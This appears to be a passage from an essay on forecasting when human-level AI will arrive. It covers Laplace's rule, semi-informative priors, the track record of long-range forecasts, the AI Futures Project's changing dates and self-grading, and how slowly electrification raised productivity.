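But the table assumes a mean of 200 years, and the true mean is unknown. If a forecaster accepts the ten-step model but sees a 10% chance that the true mean is only ten years, that possibility alone gives about a 5% chance of arrival within a decade, as much as the single-discovery model. Hanson's confidence therefore depends less on gradual progress than on his belief that AI is not already most of the way there. In 2019 he thought people could "roughly guess that we're not almost there", and he relied on experienced researchers for that guess.

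### Laplace's rule

Another way to get a long estimate is to use AI's past record instead of expert opinion. AI got its name and became a research field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and human-level AI has not appeared in the 70 years since. Forecasters can make an estimate from this fact alone using Laplace's rule, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance of an event from its past record.

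The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, $p$, and begins by considering every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each year of failure makes high values less plausible. After $n$ failures, the probability that the next $m$ years also fail is

$$\int_0^1 (n+1)(1-p)^{n}(1-p)^{m}\,dp=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

With $n=70$ and $m=10$, the probability of continued failure is 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. The probability of continued failure falls to one half when $m=71$, so the median is in 2097. The chance of no success after 639 years is still 10%, and the mean wait is infinite, because $p$ could always be extremely small under this rule.

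The result depends a lot on when the count begins. Someone who thought serious attempts began only with the deep-learning boom of about 2012 would count 14 failures. The chance of success within ten years would then be 10/25, or 40%, and the median wait would be 15 years.

Laplace's rule also starts from an absurd estimate. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, so in 1956 it would have implied an even chance of human-level AI by 1957.

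### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson designed his semi-informative priors to fix this. A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at the evidence, and Davidson's are "semi-informative" because they use some general knowledge about research but not detailed knowledge of AI. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* is Davidson's summary of the work, and it comes with a tool that lets readers enter their own assumptions. Hanson was one of the reviewers of the full report.

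Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower starting chance, which he judges from how often other ambitious research goals have succeeded. If the chance in the first year was $f$, then after $n$ years of failure the chance in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{1/f+n}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case where $f$ is one half. The next table uses the same 70 years of failure and varies only the starting chance.

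| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within the next 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 12% | 71 years |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 169 years |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1,069 years |

A low starting chance makes the 70 failures less surprising, so they change the forecast less. At 1 in 300, the median happens to be almost the same as the 372 years from Hanson's survey.

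Davidson's other main change, which brings the date forward, is to also count trials by the amount of research or computation, because a year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computing power than a year in the 1960s. Suppose the field has used 70 units of research and will use another 70 in the next ten years. With a starting chance of 1 in 300 per trial, counting units of research instead of years raises the chance of success within the decade from 3% to 16%. Davidson combined several such versions in 2021, and his central estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

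Neither method uses evidence of how good AI has become. Each would give the same estimate even if the field had made no visible progress since 1956, as long as the years and resources were the same. Davidson left this evidence out because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust.

Laplace's 12% is equivalent to odds of 10 to 71. If someone thinks recent progress was five times as likely in a world where human-level AI is less than ten years away as in one where it isn't, the adjusted odds are 50 to 71, or 41%. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, the same evidence raises the probability from 3% to 12%.

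Hanson in effect argues that this factor is close to one, because demonstrations in every earlier boom also looked impressive. Much of his disagreement with people who have short timelines is about the size of this factor.

### What progress since 2020 has changed

The assumption of a constant pace has held up worst. Cardie's answer implied human-level language processing in about 2093, and Kautz's in about 2196. The GDPval results don't cover everything people do with language, but they make dates that late look badly wrong for much of the field.

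Hanson's own survey contained an early sign of this, though an average over twenty years was bound to hide it. In 2012 and 2013, no respondents reported acceleration. By July 2016 four had, and three of them, including Kautz on language, said it had begun only in the previous few years.

His condition about similar tools has also failed. In 2012, language, analogical reasoning and mathematical proof were largely separate subfields with their own methods. Now one model can work on all three, so adding up the separate distances no longer makes much sense. This also counts against the idea that intelligence needs a different tool for each kind of task, although a large model may well contain many specialised parts learned in training.

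Hanson's argument that AI advances in small steps has held up better. METR's time horizons have risen fairly steadily over many releases, and no single discovery accounts for most of the gain. But gradual progress can also be fast. The forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research in a few years extrapolate from this kind of smooth trend, so they no longer disagree with Hanson about whether progress comes in a few large jumps.

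Researchers' opinions have changed too. In 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to hear anyone with broad experience of AI say that it was almost there. Paul Christiano now warns of a takeover within three years. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson says that a few weeks of news from late 2026 would "absolutely" have looked to him, twenty years earlier, like the start of an AI "Singularity".

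Hanson might reply that the demonstrations of 1983 would also have amazed someone in 1963. That reply is weaker now that AI has moved beyond mostly demonstrations and customers pay for it on a large scale. According to *My AI Opinions*, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal-computer companies at the same stage.

Hanson's own measure is AI's share of pay. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach the annual revenue of $200 billion that Wiblin expects by the end of 2026, their combined revenue will be roughly 0.2% of world output. The share is still very low, as Hanson said, but it is no longer rising slowly, since the two companies' revenue has been growing severalfold a year. Growth that fast can't last long, because eight more doublings would take the share to about half of world output.

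Hanson's distrust of abstract questions is still justified, because answers about distant milestones change greatly with the wording. But overconfident people can be wrong in either direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and, to a lesser degree, AI experts had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

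The 2150 estimate could still be right. AI still can't do every job, and robotics, which was among the slowest fields in Hanson's survey, remains behind language. But anyone who forecasts a wait of a century now has to explain why progress would slow down a great deal, and can no longer rely on the pace of 1992 to 2012 as the reason.

Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that world population will peak in about thirty years and then decline because of low fertility. With fewer people, the economy would shrink and innovation would nearly stop, perhaps for many centuries. Cheap human-level AI could prevent this by replacing the missing workers, but only if it arrived before the decline had gone too far. On this argument, if AI has not arrived by the second half of this century, it could be delayed for hundreds of years. A forecaster could therefore reasonably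 give some probability to very late dates while still expecting AI within a few decades.

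## How well long-range date predictions have held up

Estimates of the time remaining range from about a year to more than a century, and each depends on dating an event that has never happened. People have been predicting human-level AI too early since the 1960s, but in recent years forecasters have more often expected particular AI achievements later than they happened. Forecasts on other subjects offer a longer record because more of them have come due.

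### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts when making grants. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from them.

Many long-range date predictions are too vague to mark as right or wrong. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. That was correct if chess computers count, since one beat the world champion in 1997, but not if the machines had to be generally intelligent.

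Precise forecasts are easier to judge. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But some are still hard to check. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources, neither with figures for 2000, and the answer also depends on what counts as a city.

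Old forecasts rarely state how confident the forecaster was. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but far too confident if they gave each one 90%. Muehlhauser also usually couldn't tell how hard the questions had been, because nobody had recorded what a simple method, such as continuing the past trend, would have predicted. The forecasters had little reason to be careful, since as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever checked the results.

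Recent AI forecasts are better in some of these respects, since many define their milestones in detail and give probabilities. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the field still lacks resolved forecasts for judging calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often events happen. AGI will arrive at most once, so its arrival can't show whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. That evidence has to come from forecasts of other events.

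### Forecasts of world politics over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last ones came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would declare itself one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or a region would break away.

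Four people in the first group and eleven in the second specialised in nuclear weapons. Nine in the second group specialised in border disputes and secession. The rest were well-educated people with other specialities.

Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

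| Average Brier score | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: same probability for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: same probability for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

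The single-probability rows show the score someone would have got by always forecasting the rate at which changes actually occurred. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

Specialists were clearly better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. Specialists' knowledge gave them no advantage in forecasts about borders.

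Errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because more things change in 25 years than in five. Comparing the forecasters with the single-probability rows allows for this. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two thirds of the single-probability error at five years and nearly nine tenths at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage. The nuclear specialists' error was still only about half the single-probability error at 25 years.

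Expertise can therefore help with forecasts 25 years ahead, but not on every subject. Averaging several people's forecasts also helped, most of all at 25 years, which gives some support for pooling opinions in surveys.

Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading much more into these results. The samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. The forecasters could also start from a list of countries with known weapons programmes. Nobody has a comparable list of successful and failed AGI projects, so AI dates are probably harder to predict.

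The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% and the others at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but if one had, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). One unprecedented event can reverse the ranking of forecasters. AGI would be such an event, so someone who has done well for years by expecting little change may be badly wrong about it.

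### How errors in technology trends grow

Forecasts of technology can start from measured trends. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested such forecasts using cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to milk production. They repeatedly picked a past year, forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

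Their basic model assumes that the logarithm of the cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. A shock isn't undone the following year, so errors accumulate. The follow-up *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the result in its simplest form:

$$\text{expected squared error} = K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

$K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock, $\tau$ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and $m$ is the number of years of past data used. The $\tau$ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five years of data, the two terms are 10 and 20, so two thirds of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the trend. With twenty years of data, they are 10 and 5.

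Technologies that improve quickly tend to have larger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the typical shock for a fast-improving technology is about 0.8 times the average yearly improvement. Dividing the expected error in cost by the yearly improvement gives a rough error, in years, for the date when a trend will reach a target.

| Expected wait until the target | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 20 years of data |
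|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 years | 4.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 20 years | 8.0 years | 5.1 years |

Many measurements of AI cover only a few years, so by this reckoning they are a reasonable basis for dates two years away and a weak one for dates twenty years away. The true errors for AI are probably larger than calculated, because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows what level the trend has to reach, which is often a guess. It also leaves out any change in the trend caused by AI speeding up its own development.

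Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies may also make trends look more dependable than they are. They began with 66 and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting early in a technology's development does not know whether its costs will fall, as they did for transistors, or rise, as they did for nuclear power.

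Expert judgment did badly in that case too. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. In a 2016 review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser cited the most thorough study of past technology forecasts he had seen, which suggested that extending measured trends usually works better than asking experts. This favours the methods behind the shortest AI estimates over surveys, as long as they extend the trend that matters for when advanced AI arrives.

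### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

Other researchers were less optimistic than Simon. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey of British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Almost all of them thought human-level AI was at least 20 years away, and their answers were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The 20-year forecasts came due in 1993 and were far too early. By 2023, when the 50-year forecasts came due, AI could write essays and computer programs but was still well short of human level in most jobs, so the forecasts of more than 50 years could still be right.

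Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many famous predictions back to their sources. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now often exaggerate it. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s, which drew Robin Hanson into the field, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem. Fewer experts in the 1980s were predicting human-level AI than Hanson's account suggests, which weakens his comparison between earlier booms and the current one.

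In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years of his range remain. If the AI Futures Project's current forecast is correct, Vinge will have been right more than thirty years in advance. However, his range covered 25 years and he attached no probability to it, so the prediction was fairly safe.

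In 2016, Muehlhauser himself confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years. He defined it as a machine able to do 95% of occupations at least as well as a typical worker. The ten years have passed and he was right. By his own standards this is weak evidence of skill, because many people would have given the same answer.

Another reason failed predictions are easier to find than successful ones is that the earliest dates are tested first. A prediction of human-level AI by 1985 had failed by 1986, but a prediction for 2150 can't fail until human-level AI arrives early or 2150 passes without it. Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so every prediction of its date that has failed was too early. A long list of such failures is evidence that people have been overconfident, but it can't show that predictions are more often too early than too late.

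### Do people always predict AI in twenty years?

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI*, using 257 predictions made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The most common predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

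Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently treated a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority as if it recorded whether the person making it was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, was counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the results for four groups.

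| Who made the prediction | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| People trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build AGI expected it sooner than the other groups did. This is unsurprising, since someone who thinks a goal is a century away is less likely to spend a career on it. The difference does not show which group is more accurate.

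Predictions of 10 to 25 years are still the most common in every group except "everyone else", although Armstrong warns that the data are extremely sparse. The predictions are not very diverse either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Grace also worried that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a prediction.

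Muehlhauser offers a plausible explanation for some of the clustering. When people have no idea how to build something, less than ten years seems too soon and more than fifty seems overconfident, so they choose a number in between. A prediction made this way contains little information about the actual date. Judging by eye from a chart of past predictions, he thought the typical predicted date had been getting later by about a year every year.

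Recent forecasts have broken this pattern, since the typical date on Metaculus has moved decades closer. People choosing a comfortable distance out of habit would not have moved so far, so the forecasters are evidently responding to something, although they may still be misjudging how much work remains.

### Benchmarks that AI reached early

AI has already reached many smaller milestones, so forecasts about them can turn out too early or too late. The Forecasting Research Institute collected a large set of such forecasts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters and subject experts debated long-term risks and made short-term forecasts, partly so the institute could check their accuracy within a few years.

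In its 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute looked at four tests of AI, covering school and university knowledge, mathematics and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved a 9.7% chance, and the AI experts 24.6%. Both groups were furthest off on a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching it by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' typical forecast and five years before the experts'.

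These four results are related, because better language models improved scores on all of them. Anyone who underestimated language models was therefore likely to be wrong on all four. But the error was large, and the people who made it included forecasters with excellent records. Those records came mainly from questions about the next few months of world politics. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the project that identified the first superforecasters looked only one to six months ahead.

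Forecasters have since sometimes overestimated progress too. In a survey about AI progress during 2025, participants expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The same participants underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

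### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Kokotajlo had been forecasting AI publicly for several years before he founded the AI Futures Project. In a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, he described how he expected AI to develop year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't an impartial judge.

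That scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The project considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' median estimates were later and have changed several times since.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 for AGI | 2030 for a superhuman coder |
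| December 2025 | Late 2029 for an automated coder | Early 2032 for an automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 for an automated coder | Mid-2030 for an automated coder |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 for SAR | About 2030 for SAR |
| November 2026 | 2027 for SAR | 2027 for SAR |

A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is more capable still. The project now expects a harder milestone sooner, so the November forecast moved further from December's than the dates alone suggest.

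The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the December revision as a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. The newspaper measured the delay from 2027, the year in the scenario. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that the group's timelines were already longer than that when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still". His own estimate had moved by about two years, to around 2030.

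In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates closer. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone shortens the wait by about six months. A substantial part of his revision therefore came from a new judgment about the horizon required, and most of the rest came from new measurements.

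In August the dates moved only slightly. Lifland and colleagues also admitted that they had never been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Some forecasters had included this possibility and others had not. They now all assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, which makes the later forecasts clearer but harder to compare with the earlier ones.

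Lifland also reviewed his April 2025 forecast. The project's model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he distrusted it and chose 2030. In August the later date looked more accurate, and he was glad he had chosen it. If SAR arrives in 2027, as he now expects, the model's date will have been too late and his own even further off.

### How the project graded its own scenario

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could compare it with what happened. For each measure, they calculated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, with 0.5 meaning half as fast. In February 2026, they put the overall figure for 2025 at about 0.65. A preliminary update in July raised it to about 0.75.

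The individual results varied widely.

| Measure | What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The most important measure was harder to grade because the project had first published a graph with an error in it. METR's time horizons at 80% success had grown 1.04 times as fast as the project's timelines model implied for a future like the scenario's, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph. Readers who relied on the graph would reasonably count this as a miss.

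The overall figure also depends on how the grades are combined. The project grouped similar predictions before averaging, which gave 58% to 66%. Without grouping, the average is 75% and the median is 84%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo converted the pace of progress into dates by stretching the scenario's timetable. In the scenario, coding automation begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves coding automation to December 2027 and superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, coding automation begins in about August 2027. In February, they thought somewhat later dates were more likely because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

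By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had added newer predictions and removed some old ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those scores, SWE-bench, had been among the slowest measures, so removing it may account for some of the increase.

They also listed what they had got wrong. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. AI companies were less secure than predicted. Their largest error was predicting that public attention would increase. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they suspect the survey was a poor measure.

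Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be too generous, especially on descriptions such as whether AI agents are "impressive in theory" but unreliable. The project published its figures and reasoning, so critics can regrade the predictions. It has done much more checking than the forecasters in Muehlhauser's review, most of whom never checked theirs. But the grades mostly cover the years before the scenario's dramatic events, and accurate predictions about revenue and coding tests in 2025 don't guarantee accurate ones about superintelligence two years later.

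### The speed-up that the model thought unlikely

The 1.7-fold speed-up in METR's November report was the largest surprise the project has recorded. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put its probability at less than 4%.

A good forecaster who gives 25 events a 4% chance each should expect about one of them to happen. But this forecast was for the central quantity in the model, less than three months ahead, so missing it is stronger evidence of a mistake than missing a minor prediction would be. If another model had given the same result a 40% chance, the odds favoring that model over the project's should rise tenfold.

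The model did less badly if the true speed-up is close to the lower end of METR's range. The project's own grades are also hard to reconcile with the new figure. In August, the speed-up from AI was among the measures furthest behind *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly in between, but at least one of the two estimates was probably well off.

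### Whether frequent revision is a fault

The project's dates moved later once and then earlier three times within a year. These revisions show that the dates are uncertain, and critics may see them as proof that nobody knows the date. But keeping a forecast unchanged after important new evidence would be worse. Revisions count against a forecast if they follow a pattern that the forecaster could have predicted.

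If Kokotajlo expects to choose an earlier date next month, he should choose it now. The direction of a good forecaster's revisions is therefore unpredictable. The project has moved towards earlier dates three times in a row, but this is only weak evidence of a problem, since three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

The wider field looks worse on this test. Forecasts from surveys, Metaculus and models based on computing power have all moved earlier since about 2020, often several times. This suggests that many forecasters reacted too slowly to evidence they already had. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this criticism of the November revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, on thezvi, arguing that people should have made much of the change months before METR's report. But the moves were not independent, because all these forecasters saw language models improve faster than expected.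 One long surprise can lead everyone to revise in the same direction several times.

Probability theory also limits how much a good forecaster should move in total. If a forecaster gives an event a probability $p$, revises it until the outcome is known, and uses evidence correctly, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to $p(1-p)$. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that is 0.25. The squares of ten five-point revisions add up to only 0.025, so frequent small changes are no cause for concern. Going from 30% to 70%, back to 30% and up to 70% again adds 0.48, and a forecaster who often does that is overreacting to the news.

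This test requires the probability of the same event at each revision, so the AI Futures Project's published medians are not enough to apply it. The project changed its assumption about deliberate slowdowns in August and its main milestone between August and November. Those changes may have been improvements, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the group is overreacting. Forecasters could avoid this by reporting the old milestone alongside any new one for a while.

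Forecasters sometimes revise their dates because they have thought again, not because they have new evidence. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader compared their own dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected the comparison after looking more closely at the numbers, and said their own views "aren't that stable on reflection". Other forecasters probably have the same difficulty but don't mention it, and a published median doesn't show it.

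Past revisions give a rough idea of how far off a current date could be. In eleven months, Lifland went from expecting an automated coder in early 2032 to expecting a more capable system in 2027, a change of more than four years. The evidence for 2027 is better than what he had in December 2025, but another year of evidence could move the date by several years again, in either direction.

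## How slowly societies take up new technology

A forecast of what AI will be able to do leaves open how long people will take to make full use of it. Earlier technologies offer evidence, and economists most often cite electricity. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this delay to explain why measured productivity was growing so slowly even though companies were buying so many computers.

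### One motor in place of one steam engine

A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

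The first manufacturers to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill still lost power to friction, and its machines still stood in fixed rows.

From the 1890s, some factories used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" let workers stop one group while the others ran, and typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was only 0.75% of total costs, which gave owners little reason to tear down a working factory.

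### Why the gains needed a new kind of factory

The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Without shafts overhead, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them and use cranes to move heavy parts. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the roof and walls no longer had to support the shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker told a technical meeting that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He was summarising manufacturers' estimates, so the true gains may have been smaller, but they were clearly worth far more than the savings on coal.

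Engineers therefore understood the advantages by about 1901, yet unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. According to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, this was mainly because it was unprofitable to replace steam- and water-powered factories that still worked. Most owners waited until they needed a new building. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old line shafts.

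Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had built to run from belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Power supply was another obstacle, because most factories with motors generated their own electricity until the 1910s. Utilities then became large enough to sell it cheaply, helped by political changes that freed them from regulation by individual towns.

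Few people knew how to design an electric factory, and they learned by building them one at a time. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, adds that skilled staff often moved between construction firms, so a firm that paid to work out a better design could not keep the knowledge to itself. Some utilities tried to speed up adoption. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and supplied the engineering work for free.

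| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power capacity |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Less than 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Productivity growth sped up late in this process. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth rose in 13 of 14 industry groups.

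Simple arithmetic explains part of the lateness. Suppose a new method saves a share $c$ of costs and accounts for a share $s$ of production. Average costs are then $1-cs$ times their old level. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, with $s$ growing at the rate $ks(1-s)$, productivity grows at the rate

$$\frac{ck\,s(1-s)}{1-cs}$$

For a method that saves 25%, this growth peaks when about 54% of production has switched. At 5% adoption, it is about a sixth of its peak rate. So even without redesign or learning, an economy would get most of the benefit long after the first factories to switch did.

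Electricity was only one cause of the surge in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to reorganise. According to the summary, David linked only about half of the acceleration to electric motors. The forty-year delay between the first power stations and the surge therefore depended partly on the timing of a war and immigration laws, and the delay for another technology could easily be shorter or longer.

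David himself warned against using electricity to predict dates. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he wrote that a technology of this kind needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits, and that these changes typically take "decades, rather than years". He found that computers' share of the services businesses got from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, almost exactly as fast as the equivalent measure for electric motors from 1899 to 1914. But he thought such close matches were probably coincidences, and that computers' future depended on decisions nobody had made yet.

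AI is easier to start using than electricity was, because an office worker can use it on an existing computer, with no new building or wiring. But steam-powered factories eventually wore out, and their owners then had to decide what to build next. A company's procedures and records don't wear out in the same way, so a firm can keep an outdated way of working for as long as it stays in business.

### The productivity J-curve

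Redesigning a company takes staff time, but national statistics mostly do not count the resulting skills and processes as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this distorts measured productivity. While firms are training workers and building new processes, measured productivity is too low, because the statistics include the labour but leave out what it produces. When firms later use the new skills and processes to make ordinary goods, measured productivity grows too fast, because the statistics count the extra goods but not the assets that helped produce them. The error first dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

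For example, suppose a company has 100 workers, and ten of them spend two years redesigning its processes.

| | Output the statistics count, per year | Output including the redesign work, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | $10 million |
| During the redesign | $9 million | $10 million |
| After | $12 million | $12 million |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% and then rises by 33%. If statisticians counted the redesign as an investment worth what it cost, output per worker would stay level and then rise by 20%. Some of that 20% is the return on the $2 million the company had invested, so even this figure overstates the company's gain in efficiency.

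Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they infer that it has built up assets its accounts leave out. With this method, they put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, mostly because of software. They found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

The method assumes that investors value companies correctly. If enthusiasm for a technology pushes share prices too high, the estimate counts the excess as useful hidden assets. The J-curve also can't show in advance that a technology will raise productivity. Two years spent on a useless redesign lower a company's measured productivity as much as two years spent on a good one. Weak productivity figures in the early years of AI are therefore compatible with large gains later but aren't evidence for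 them.

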